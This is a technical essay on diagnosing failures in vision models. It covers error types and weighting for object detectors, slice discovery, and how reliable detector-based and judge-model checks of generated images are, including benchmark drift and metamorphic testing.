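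Suppose a garden photo has five labelled objects: a robin, a finch, a squirrel, a cat and a blackbird. A detector returns six boxes.

| Detection | Confidence | Largest overlap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "robin" | 0.95 | 0.82 with the robin | Correct |
| "robin" | 0.80 | 0.61 with the robin | Duplicate |
| "robin" | 0.75 | 0.70 with the finch | Classification |
| "squirrel" | 0.65 | 0.35 with the squirrel | Localisation |
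| "dog" | 0.50 | 0.30 with the cat | Both |
| "finch" | 0.40 | 0.04 with the blackbird | Background |

TIDE counts the blackbird and the cat as missed objects. The cat counts because TIDE does not assume that a box with both the wrong class and a poor position belongs to any particular object. The finch and the squirrel also lack a correct detection, but they don't count as missed because the classification and localisation errors already account for them. The detector therefore makes seven errors on this photo, two of which are missed objects.

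Occasionally a box fits two error types. If the squirrel sat next to the cat, a "squirrel" box might overlap the squirrel by 0.3 and the cat by 0.6. TIDE would classify this as a localisation error, a choice that Bolya and colleagues describe as largely arbitrary. This ambiguity affected about 0.78% of the predictions of Mask R-CNN, a popular detector.

### Weighing a type by correcting it

TIDE corrects all errors of one type and measures how much the detector's average precision (AP) rises. It does this instead of counting errors because a false positive with low confidence does little harm, so a count is a poor guide to what a developer should fix.

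To compute AP for one class, a program ranks all detections of that class by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. At each level of recall, the program uses the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. The weight of an error type is then

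$$\Delta AP_o = AP_o - AP$$

where $AP_o$ is the average precision after correction *o*.

Suppose a test set contains four robins. The detector's top "robin" detection is correct, the second is on the background, the third is correct, and the fourth is a badly placed box around the third robin. The detector misses the fourth robin. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.25 and 2/3 from there to a recall of 0.5, so AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3, or 41.7%.

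| Correction | New AP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the background detection | 50.0% | 8.3 |
| Move the badly placed box | 62.5% | 20.8 |
| Remove the missed robin from the count | 55.6% | 13.9 |

There is one error of each type, but the localisation error costs the most.

TIDE measures each gain from the detector's original output. An earlier toolkit for COCO, a standard collection of photos of everyday objects, corrected the error types one after another and kept each correction in place, so each gain depended on the order. In the robin example, deleting the background detection adds 8.3 points if it comes first but 16.7 if it comes last. Bolya and colleagues found the same problem with real detections. Background errors looked far less important when the toolkit corrected them before classification errors instead of after. The drawback of TIDE's approach is that the separate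 gains do not add up to the full improvement. In the robin example, the original AP plus the three gains comes to 84.7%, but making all three corrections together gives 100%.

One of their comparisons shows what we can learn from the weights. They tested a version of Mask R-CNN that outlines each object pixel by pixel, with and without "mask scoring", which adjusts a detection's confidence based on the predicted fit of its outline. The AP figures use an overlap threshold of 0.5, and the error columns give the possible gain in points.

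| | AP | Classification | Localisation | Background | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 58.1 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| With mask scoring | 58.3 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 |

Mask scoring barely changed AP, but it substantially reduced localisation error and made the other three types of error slightly worse.

The weights also depend on the tolerance. When Bolya and colleagues raised the overlap threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 for the same set of Mask R-CNN boxes, the weight of localisation errors rose from 6.2 to 55.1 points, and that of classification errors fell from 3.3 to 0.2.

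Some evidence suggests that weighing errors is more useful than counting them. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) used weights of this kind to choose which photos people should label for further training. They compared this with choosing photos that were unusual for the detector. On street scenes, the unusual photos contained more errors (about 86 per photo against 83), but the detector trained on them scored 0.31 points lower. On COCO, the number of errors was nearly equal, and the detector trained on the unusual photos scored 0.63 points lower. These differences are small and come from a single training run per method and dataset.

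### Why the types need no human judgement

The six types follow from the format of the labels. A label consists of a class and a box, so a detection can have the wrong class, the wrong position or both. Each object should have exactly one detection, so an object can also have too many detections or none, and a detection can lie where there is no object. A program can test for each type by comparing classes and box overlaps. Generated pictures come without such labels, so people have to define the categories in taxonomies of image defects.

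*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) used an earlier scheme that relied more on human judgement. It sorted false positives into poor localisation (including duplicates) and confusion with similar objects, other objects, or the background. Someone had to decide which classes were similar, and the groups included all vehicles, all animals including people, and airplanes with birds. This is manageable for the paper's 20 classes, but much harder for a dataset with more than 1,200.

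Hoiem and colleagues counted only the most confident false positives, up to the number of true objects in the class. In one detector's results for animals, 9% of these were on the background, and most were confusions with other animals. They also estimated how much AP would rise if all errors of one type were removed, which later became TIDE's main measure. Removing every background error would have raised AP for animals by only 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1.

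They studied missed objects separately. One of them labelled objects in seven classes by hand for occlusion, viewpoint and visible parts, so the team could compare performance on, say, hidden and unhidden airplanes. The detectors did very badly on heavily hidden objects, but these were so rare that fixing this would have raised average precision by 0.05 or less. TIDE measures misses and false positives on the same scale. Its six error types do not describe the objects that a detector misses, but the toolbox can also limit its corrections to errors on objects with a given property. Bolya and colleagues did this for size, which can be computed from the existing labels. Two detectors, TridentNet and HTC, had the same classification and localisation error overall, but TridentNet did better on medium-sized objects and HTC on large ones. Doing the same analysis for occlusion or viewpoint would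 still require extra labels.

TIDE still depends on human judgement, because people drew the labels. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident errors on COCO for each of several error types. Wrong or questionable labels accounted for 66 of the "both" errors, 57 of the background errors, 32 of the localisation errors and 7 of the classification errors. Some labels were missing, and others involved ambiguous cases, such as whether an action figure counts as a person. Many of the detector's most confident "errors" may therefore be correct.

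The six types also work for some generative models. Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026), in *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, asked three models to write the names and box coordinates of surgical instruments as text. The models gave no confidence scores, so the team could not rank their detections or compute AP and could only count errors. Without extra training, Qwen2.5 made 1,313 classification errors and 229 localisation errors, compared with 1,516 and 171 for Grounding DINO, a purpose-built detector. LLaVA 1.5 listed all seven instruments for every photo and made 4,220 errors of the "both" type. The categories still applied because the models output classes and boxes, but the method of weighing them could not be used without confidence scores.

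### A type of error is not yet a cause

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) found in *What's in the Black Box?* that when a detector makes many localisation errors, trying to improve the part that positions boxes is often a mistake.

They examined two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Both start with many candidate regions. A component called the regressor adjusts each box, and a classifier scores it for every class and for "background". A final step removes duplicates: where boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. For each object that a detector failed to find, Miller and colleagues looked for the step that went wrong:

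- no candidate region overlapped the object by at least 0.5;
- a candidate did, but the regressor moved it away;
- the classifier gave well-placed boxes a high score only for the wrong class;
- the classifier treated all well-placed boxes as background;
- a well-placed box had the right class, but the final step removed it in favour of a worse box with a higher score.

The last three causes of misses all come from the classifier's scores. On COCO, they accounted for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's, while the regressor accounted for 2.5% and 0.1%. TIDE, however, assigned about 40% of the misses to localisation errors, with or without a wrong class.

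Suppose the detector draws two boxes for the squirrel. One overlaps it by 0.7 and has a score of 0.6, and the other overlaps it by 0.4 and has a score of 0.8. The final step keeps the second box, and TIDE reports a localisation error, although the regressor had drawn a good box. This also helps explain the mask-scoring result, where localisation error fell because confidence scores changed.

Localisation error can rise because a detector improves. If a detector starts to find objects it used to miss but places their boxes badly, those objects count as localisation errors instead of misses. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) offers this explanation for why Poly-DETR had a slightly higher localisation error than PolarNeXt (9.1 against 8.7).

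Finding the faulty component requires access to the detector's inner steps, and it doesn't explain why the component failed. Miller and colleagues found that confusion between classes was the main problem on photos of household objects that a person rotated in front of a robot. They suspect that the training data contained too few photos from such angles, but they did not test this by retraining.

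### Labels for what is unusual about a photo

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) provides a much larger counterpart, for classifiers, to Hoiem and colleagues' hand-made labels for occlusion and viewpoint. Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos with three typical photos of its class, which were the ones a standard classifier had labelled correctly with the most confidence. They ticked any of 16 factors that made the photo differ, such as pose, background, lighting, texture or an object in the way, and added a short description.

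Annotators ticked "pose" for about 80% of photos and "background" for about 71%, so these factors say little about any one photo. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore used a language model to select the ticked factor closest to the written description. They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on photos with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all photos}}$$

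A Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed or type), so its error rate was roughly 33% on these photos, compared with 16% overall. Some groups are small, however. Only 80 photos had "blocked by another object" as their main factor, so that ratio has a standard error of about 0.3.

Such labels can also reveal side effects of a change in training. Randomly altering the colours of training photos made a classifier more robust to unusual colours but less robust to unusual poses.

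The factors are associated with errors but may not cause them. For example, a photo of an unusual breed may also have an unusual background. ImageNet's labels are also less accurate for the factors on which the best models do worst, so some apparent weaknesses may be labelling mistakes. Only one person annotated each photo, except in a subset used for quality checks, and factors outside the list of 16 can appear only in the written descriptions.

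### Slice discovery for detectors

Slice discovery does not use a fixed list of factors, but methods such as Domino usually give each photo a single embedding. This suits a classifier, which makes one prediction per photo. A detector can find one car in a photo and miss another, and a single embedding cannot separate the detected car from the missed one.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead embeds each detection and each missed object separately. It crops the object's box and a region twice its size, embeds both, and joins the results, so that the embedding reflects the object and its surroundings. An algorithm then finds dense clusters of errors and leaves out isolated errors. To estimate precision and recall for a cluster, the system adds correct detections whose embeddings lie close to it. Finally, a vision-language model answers questions about each error, and a language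 model turns the answers into a description of the cluster.

For a car detector, VISLIX found 13 slices, including cars at airports and cars near motorcycles. In the motorcycle slice, only 12% of the detections were correct. Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance tried VISLIX and generally liked it, though two found the explanations superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. One was that a dog detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely problem was that these objects partly hid the dog.

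Users can also test their own ideas in VISLIX, but the test is biased. One expert suspected that snow made cars harder to detect and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The search returned five false positives and eight missed cars, and VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. VISLIX searches written explanations, which exist only for errors. A correctly detected car in snow is counted only if its embedding is close to that of an error, so precision and recall could be low even if snow made no difference.

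*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes correct detections from the start. A language model generates conditions, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits them. A condition counts as an error slice if errors become more common as the score rises. But the method uses the steepest rise in any part of the ranking, so some conditions may pass by chance.

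To test GH-ESD, three researchers defined 21 slices from the errors of four detectors. On average, 73% of the method's ten top-ranked items belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best competing method. But Zhang and colleagues had replaced every prediction outside the known slices with the correct answer. This removed the isolated errors that make slices hard to find, so GH-ESD may do worse on a detector's unedited output.

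## How can a generated output be judged wrong?

Generated pictures and texts come without the recorded answers that TIDE relies on, so a tester needs another way to check correctness. A search for systematic failures groups the outputs that this check rejects, so the check's mistakes affect the search's results. If the check often rejects correct pictures of suitcases under tables, the search will report suitcases under tables as a weakness of the model.

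### Reference answers and programs

The closest substitute for a label is a reference answer. It works for questions with one right answer, such as those in Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of easy questions from Kelly and colleagues. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four). Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, separated by semicolons. A program that compares texts character by character would reject an answer with commas, which is fair because the prompt specified semicolons. It would also reject "Green" where the reference has "green", even though the colour is the same. So the tester has to decide which differences matter, even when the right answer is undisputed.

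Comparing an output with a reference becomes unreliable for longer texts. Suppose the reference summary of a story is "The robin left its nest at noon". The summary "At midday the bird flew off" is acceptable but shares only two words with the reference. "The robin left its nest at midnight" is wrong but shares every word except one. A score based on shared words would rank the wrong summary higher.

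A program can sometimes check an answer without a reference answer to compare it with. It can run a model's code on test inputs, count the words in an essay with a 200-word limit, or put a proposed solution back into an equation. These checks accept right answers that the tester never thought of, but they only cover what the tester can write down as a rule. A word count doesn't show whether the essay makes sense, and code that passes ten tests may still fail on other inputs.

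### Running detectors on generated pictures

To check a generated picture, a program first has to identify what is in it. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector trained on COCO photos. Its 553 prompts describe simple things, such as two named objects, up to four of the same object, a colour or a position. The detector finds and outlines the objects, CLIP classifies each object's colour with the background masked out, and the coordinates of the bounding boxes give the positions. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the original benchmark was released, *GenEval*'s verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

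Some mistakes follow directly from the rules. The position rule limits how far two bounding boxes may overlap, so it will probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table. If an object has holes, the background shows through and can change the colour verdict.

In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate detector check for prompts that rule something out, such as "a non-wooden bench". The check first requires every named object to be present, because a picture with no bench at all would otherwise pass. Separate models then outline the objects, identify their colours and materials, and estimate which object is nearer.

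A check of this kind also needs a rule for close calls, and the rule can affect the results. When it is unclear whether a horse stands in front of a computer mouse, the image fails the prompt "in front of" and passes "not in front of". For colour, the rule favours the positive requirement instead. A cup that is nearly as orange as it is red passes as "red" and fails as "non-red". Elfatairy and colleagues found the largest effect of negation for colour, with accuracy falling from 85.0% for a single positive requirement to 31.3% for a single negated one. The rule for close calls could account for part of that drop.

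Detectors are much weaker on actions than on objects. *EPIC* describes a system that checks each generated picture with detectors and other tools, then edits or redraws it until it passes. In a sample of 1,000 of these checks, 91.7% of the tools' "satisfied" verdicts matched the labels from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. But the tools confirmed only 61.8% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol labeled satisfied, and only 36.7% of those about actions and who performs them.

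### Asking questions about a picture

Another approach is to ask a vision-language model questions about the picture. In *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers. For "three red birds", the questions might be what animals are in the picture, how many there are and what colour they are. The vision-language model answers from the picture alone, and the score is the share of answers that match. An alternative method, VQAScore, uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

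Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called Soft-TIFA. A judge answers one question for each requirement, and the method averages the probabilities of the right answers. If a picture scores 0.99 for birds, 0.90 for red and 0.10 for three, the ordinary average is 0.66, which reasonably summarizes how many requirements the picture meets. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 0.45. A single clear failure lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average, so Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the picture satisfies the whole prompt.

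On the 800 new prompts, each with three to ten requirements, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean agreed with people better than the older methods did. Given a correct and an incorrect picture chosen at random, it had a 94.5% chance of scoring the correct one higher, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. However, a score can rank pictures well and still give the wrong failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6% by the geometric mean, while people judged only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. One reason is that pictures that fail the prompt still contribute partial scores to the average, as in the bird example, where a picture with the wrong count contributes 0.45.

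The results also depend heavily on whether one scores individual requirements or whole prompts. With expanded prompts, Qwen-Image met 85.3% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 35.8% of the prompts. If each requirement had an independent 85.3% chance of being met, about 38% of prompts would succeed, so the low figure mostly reflects the number of requirements per prompt.

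Any list of questions can be incomplete. The system in *EPIC* converts each prompt into a list of requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol compared these lists with the prompts and judged them complete for 781 of Kamath and colleagues' 800 prompts, which follow fixed templates, but for only 147 of 200 prompts from DrawBench, an older test set. If a requirement is missing from the list, an image that violates it won't be marked wrong for doing so. Questions derived from a prompt can also miss artifacts, such as a bird with two beaks in an image of "three red birds". *DynEval* (2026) therefore scores image quality together with the match to the prompt, and *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) uses judge models to check for specific failure modes.

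### How well do judge models agree with people?

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a large judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for requirements that a detector cannot test, such as facial expressions, artistic style and cause and effect. The judge receives the picture, the prompt and a description of each test point, and returns a yes or no with a written reason for each point. The reasons help sort failures, although they can be wrong, as can the yes-or-no answers.

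Wang and colleagues report that the judge ranks image generators much as people do. This is weaker evidence than agreement on individual pictures. A judge that wrongly rejected one good picture in seven from every generator would barely change the ranking, but it would give a developer a long list of false failures. Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller judge that others can run themselves, using about 300,000 of Gemini's verdicts. The smaller judge has probably learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

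Elfatairy and colleagues had three people label each of 600 generated images, then compared the majority verdict on each image with the verdicts of eight judge models and their own detector check. Agreement (kappa) was 0.74 for the best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, and 0.72 for the detector check, which needs a tenth of the memory. The detector score may be slightly too high because the team had set some of the check's thresholds on 140 of the same images.

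How the question was asked made a large difference. When Qwen3-VL-32B had to judge the whole prompt at once, its kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.48. For "a non-wooden bench", the usual question was whether the bench was wooden, and the right answer was "no". Asking whether it was non-wooden lowered kappa for all eight judges, by between 0.01 and 0.19. In a study of how generators handle negation, the judge's own errors with negation could therefore be counted as the generator's. It seems safest to ask a judge short, positive questions about one requirement at a time.

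Judge models also make simple visual mistakes. In Humanity's First Exam, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and judging whether a picture shows three red birds takes the same counting and recognition skills.

People remain the standard for all these comparisons, but they don't always agree either. In Elfatairy and colleagues' study, kappa between one annotator and the other two was 0.66. The team compared the automatic checks with the majority of all three annotators, which is a steadier reference than one annotator, so this result doesn't show that the checks are more accurate than a person. Kamath and colleagues asked annotators whether a picture matched the prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well formed, so that ugly pictures wouldn't be marked down for accuracy. All three annotators gave the same answer for 85.1% of pictures. Wiles and colleagues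 (2025) found in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* that a metric may do better in one evaluation setting and worse in another, so the way researchers collect human ratings can change which automatic check looks best.

### What judge error does to a failure rate

Let *p* be the true share of failures. The sensitivity *s* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the specificity *c* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The judge then flags

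$$\text{observed failure rate} = p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)$$

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are failures, so the true failure rate *p* is 0.05. A judge with sensitivity *s* = 0.90 and specificity *c* = 0.86 catches 45 of the 50 failures but also flags 133 of the 950 good outputs. The measured failure rate is therefore 17.8% instead of 5%, and only about a quarter of the flagged outputs (45 of 178) are real failures.

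A check whose flags are mostly right on a weak generator's images can produce mostly false alarms on a strong generator's. Elfatairy and colleagues' detector check passed 85% of the images that people accepted, and the published figures imply that it flagged about 88% of those that people rejected. People rejected roughly two-thirds of the images in that test, so about 92% of the flags were right. At the same rates, only about 24% of the flags would be right for a generator that failed 5% of the time.

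If *s* and *c* are known, a tester can turn the formula around to estimate the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed failure rate} - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}$$

In the example, this gives a true failure rate of (0.178 − 0.14)/0.76, or 5%. But a small error in the specificity changes the estimate considerably. If the specificity is really 0.88, the true failure rate is 7.4%, and if it is 0.84, the rate is 2.4%. The correction also doesn't show which of the 178 flagged outputs are real failures.

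If the judge's errors are spread evenly across outputs, they make real slices harder to discover. For example, if a judge fails 14% of good outputs and passes 10% of bad ones, a slice with a true failure rate of 20%, against 5% elsewhere, would have measured rates of 29.2% and 17.8%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to about 11. Errors concentrated on one kind of output are worse, because they look exactly like a slice where the model really does fail more often.

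People can recheck the flagged outputs, which in the example means looking at 178 instead of 1,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the five failures that the judge missed. A second judge can also be used. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports results from two judges of different model families that answered the same questions. This guards against errors specific to one judge, though two models can make the same mistake.

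### Do checks get worse with age?

Kamath and colleagues tested whether GenEval's results still match human judgments. They collected 23,226 human judgments of pictures from eight generators released since 2022. The table gives the share of correct pictures for five of these generators.

| Generator | According to GenEval | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
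| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores differ from people's by about three points or less for the two oldest generators, but by 17.7 points for Gemini. That gap is enough to change the ranking, since people put Gemini first of all eight generators and GenEval put it third. When the generators received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's pictures, which leaves almost no real failures for the benchmark to find.

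Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the images that generators produce. The GenEval detector was trained on photos that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them, and it misclassified a table drawn by Bagel, a 2025 model, as a bench.

However, much of the widening gap would appear even if the check had not become any less accurate. A check that always caught 81% of failures and always rejected 20% of correct pictures would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 45% and Gemini 76%, almost exactly what GenEval reported. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the failures it missed would nearly cancel out the correct pictures it rejected. Gemini makes so few mistakes that the check would miss few failures, but it would still reject 20% of the correct pictures, which would pull the score down. For Qwen-Image, this check would produce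 an even larger gap than GenEval did. So the gap shows that GenEval now badly underrates good generators, but it is weak evidence that the detector has become worse at judging individual pictures.

A second test by Kamath and colleagues gives better evidence that judges go out of date. They ran VQAScore with three judge models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, and measured how well each separated correct from incorrect pictures, which does not depend on how common failures are. Each judge did well on generators released before it and progressively worse on later ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, possibly because short questions about single requirements are less sensitive to changes in style. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period.

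*EPIC* includes a 2026 audit of GenEval's rejections. GenEval failed 227 of the system's pictures, but GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (84%). These included all 16 rejected pictures of two objects and 35 of the 41 that GenEval rejected for a wrong count. In one of those 35, GenEval's detector counted two apples, while GPT-5.5 accepted the picture as showing three. If GPT-5.5 was right, only 37 of the 227 rejections were real failures.

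The audit covers only one system's pictures, and GPT-5.5's own judgments can be wrong. The audit also covers only rejected pictures, so it can't show how many bad pictures GenEval passed. But a developer who searched those 227 rejections for patterns would probably learn more about GenEval's detector than about the image generator.

### Comparing outputs with each other

A metamorphic test can find errors without a known correct answer by comparing outputs for related inputs. For example, the sine function satisfies sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*), so a program that gives different results for the two sides has a bug.

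Shen, Shu and colleagues (*MetaLogic*, 2025) apply this idea to image generators by writing pairs of prompts that mean the same thing. They generated 1,600 images with Flux.dev and DALL·E 3, and a detector listed the objects in each. A pair counted as a mismatch if the two images contained different objects or different numbers of them. For prompts that specified positions, the detector also had to find the objects in the same arrangement. The table shows each rule in its simplest form, but many of the test prompts were longer.

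| Rule | Two prompts with the same meaning | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | a cat with either a dog or an apple; a cat with a dog, or a cat with an apple | 86% |
| Associative | both a cat and a dog, along with an apple; a cat, along with both a dog and an apple | 73% |
| De Morgan | no cat or dog; no cat and no dog | 59% |
| Commutative | a cat and a dog; a dog and a cat | 54% |
| Complement | a cat; it is not true that there is no cat | 52% |

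A mismatch rate can be higher than the failure rate for single images, because one wrong image is enough to make a pair mismatch. If each image had an independent 32% chance of being wrong, 54% of pairs would contain at least one wrong image. The test can also miss failures. If a generator leaves out the dog both times, the images match and the pair passes.

Some mismatches may come from a change of seed instead of the wording. *MetaLogic* compares only reworded prompts, so its figures don't separate the effect of wording from variation between seeds. A tester could estimate that variation by running each prompt with two seeds and counting how often the two images disagree.

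The test also requires the prompt to specify whatever the comparison checks. "A cat or a dog" allows a picture of either animal, so even a perfect generator could produce a mismatch. "No cat" allows any scene without a cat. Shen and colleagues avoided such prompts by repeating the same objects on both sides of an "or" and by using double negatives. The resulting prompts are convoluted, and the generators sometimes put words in the picture instead of drawing the scene. The high rate for the distributive rule may therefore reflect awkward prompts as much as logic, as Shen and colleagues partly acknowledge.

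More generally, two different images are both acceptable if each has every property the prompt specifies. For "three red birds", a comparison should include the number, the colour and the kind of object, but not a fence or the sky. *MetaLogic*'s rule is stricter, since an extra object in the background of one image could count as a mismatch. Such false alarms were probably uncommon, because when Shen and colleagues inspected random samples of ten flagged pairs, about 90% were genuine mismatches. They did not inspect samples of the pairs that passed.

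Metamorphic tests work for text too. A tester can ask a language model which of two people is older, then swap the order of the names. The model should name the same person both times, and a program can check this without knowing either person's age. The test does not work for a prompt like "write a poem about a robin", because two good poems may share only their subject.

### One try, any try or every try

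After choosing a check, a tester has to decide how many outputs for the same input must pass. Suppose a model has a fixed success rate on a prompt and its runs are independent.

| Success rate | At least one of four passes | All four pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 75% | 99.6% | 32% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 89% |

The right standard depends on how the outputs are used. Someone who asks for four pictures and keeps the best needs only one success. Elfatairy and colleagues compute how often at least one image is correct, as well as the share of individual images that are correct. An automated process that acts on every answer needs all of them to be right.

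Kelly and colleagues wrote Humanity's First Exam to measure the stricter standard. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The best five models scored 96–98% on a single try. They averaged 85.8% by the strict standard, but all reached 100% by the lenient standard, which requires only one success in four tries. Their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among twelve representative models, the lowest consistency score was 18.6%, although all twelve reached at least 98.5% by the lenient standard. A single score can therefore hide most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

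Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so these figures do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Their standard also requires every answer to be correct, whereas a metamorphic test checks only that answers agree, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass.

For slice discovery, the success rate is usually more informative than either extreme, but it takes many runs to measure. If the true rate is 75%, an estimate from four runs has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and one from 100 runs has a standard error of about 4. Running many similar prompts a few times each and combining the results often takes less compute, and gives a success rate for the group instead of for one prompt.

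Judge errors also have a larger effect under the strict standards. The judge from the earlier example passes 86% of good outputs, so if its errors were independent, a perfect model would pass all four runs on only 55% of prompts. If one success in four is enough, the failures the judge misses matter more. It misses 10% of them, so a model that always failed would still appear to succeed on 34% of prompts.

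## Does slice discovery work on image generators?

Slice discovery for classifiers relies on labelled photos. An image generator doesn't come with these, but a tester can write any prompt and generate as many pictures from it as the budget allows. All the pictures from one prompt already share a description, so the tester doesn't have to find coherent groups by clustering, as Domino does. The remaining difficulties are choosing which of an unlimited number of prompts to test and knowing whether to trust the judge that marks the pictures.

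### A tree of prompts

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) tested more than a million prompts on a single generator. The team started with a vocabulary of 758 entities, such as "dog" or "bridge", and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials, actions, weather and art styles. They generated the first list with a language model, then added frequent terms from COCO captions and T2I-CompBench, a set of test prompts. They left out very specific terms, so the list has "tower" but not "Eiffel Tower". The vocabulary covers about 90% of the entities and attributes in two benchmarks not used to build it.

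The prompts form a tree. The first layer contains only entities, and each of the next two layers adds one attribute, so a path might run from "dog" to "jumping dog" to a jumping dog against a snowy background. A path can't include two attributes from the same category, such as "big" and "small", and a language model was used to remove pairs that make no sense. That leaves about 7.36 million possible prompts, all written from one template.

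The generator draws 25 pictures for each prompt. A judge model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then answers one multiple-choice question about the entity and one about each attribute. The options are the right answer, up to five similar terms, "Others" and "Can not answer", which is for distorted objects. The prompt's success rate is the share of answers that match the prompt. A prompt with a rate below 0.8 counts as an error slice.

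Testing all 7.36 million prompts would take 184 million pictures, so Chen and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first is pruning. If "dog" fails, the search skips every longer prompt about dogs, on the assumption that adding attributes only makes a picture harder to draw. This assumption has exceptions, since "a red strawberry" may be easier to draw than "a strawberry". Pruning also keeps each reported failure as short as possible.

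The second shortcut is a small neural network that predicts the success rate of untested prompts from the text embeddings of their entities and attributes. The search retrains the network after every 10,000 prompts and first tests the prompts with the lowest predicted success rates. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), an older model, the search needed about 12,500 third-layer prompts to find 10,000 slices. At the average failure rate for that layer, it would have needed about 22,700.

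The table gives the results for SD1.5 and for SDXL Turbo, a later model that draws a picture in a single step.

| | SD1.5: tested | Slices | Share | SDXL Turbo: tested | Slices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alone | 758 | 162 | 21% | 758 | 91 | 12% |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 | 84% | 150,170 | 108,111 | 72% |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 | 44% | 889,487 | 331,740 | 37% |
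| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 | 56% | 1,040,415 | 439,942 | 42% |

SDXL Turbo fails less often in every layer but has far more slices in total. Because it passes more of the short prompts, pruning removes less of the tree and the search tests more than twice as many prompts. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the totals. The layers aren't directly comparable either, since the third contains only extensions of prompts that passed.

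The meaning of "error slice" has also changed. In Domino, a slice is a group on which the model does worse than on everything else. FailureAtlas instead uses a fixed pass mark. 84% of prompts with one attribute fall below it, which reflects SD1.5's general weakness with attributes more than any particular weak spot. FailureAtlas also lists every candidate slice before it starts searching, so it can't find one outside its vocabulary. Each prompt has a single entity, so the search can't find failures that involve two objects, such as a suitcase under a table.

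A list of 247,430 slices is too long for a developer to read. The predictor works because failures cluster. A generator that fails on one energetic action for an entity tends to fail on others. The failures therefore follow broader patterns, but the search does not merge its findings into a shorter list of those patterns.

The conference version of *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure of over 247,000 slices for SD1.5, but provides case studies instead of full counts for two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux.1-dev. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often draws a red tomato when asked for a pink one, though it can draw a purple one. Flux.1-dev often fails to draw a grey camera but succeeds with other colours. These cases show that the method can find odd failures in better models, but not how common such failures are.

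### How reliable is a single slice?

The success rate is easy to misread because it counts matching answers rather than fully correct pictures. If all 25 pictures show a tomato but none of the tomatoes is pink, half of the answers match and the success rate is 50%. The published rates fit this reading. SD1.5 scored 57% on a prompt that specified the colours of a clock and its background, which is possible with 43 matching answers out of 75 but not with any whole number of pictures out of 25. So when SD1.5 scores 50% for a person bending down, it probably drew a person nearly every time but almost never drew one bending.

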